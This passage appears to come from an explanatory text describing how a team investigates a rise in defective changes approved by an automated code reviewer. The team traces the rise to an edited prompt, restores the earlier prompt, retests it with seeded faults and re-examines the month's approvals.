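The team stops automatic merging and looks at the second reviews. People found 7 defective changes among the 40 approvals, compared with 3 in a normal month. That difference alone could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the results on the seeded faults. The team finds in the log that someone edited the reviewer's prompt at the start of the month. With the old prompt, the reviewer catches 15 of the same 20 faults and rejects 2 of the sound versions. The team restores the old prompt, tests it on 20 new faults, and turns automatic merging back on if the results are normal. It also has people re-examine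 that month's approved changes, starting with those that affect payments, permissions or customers' data.
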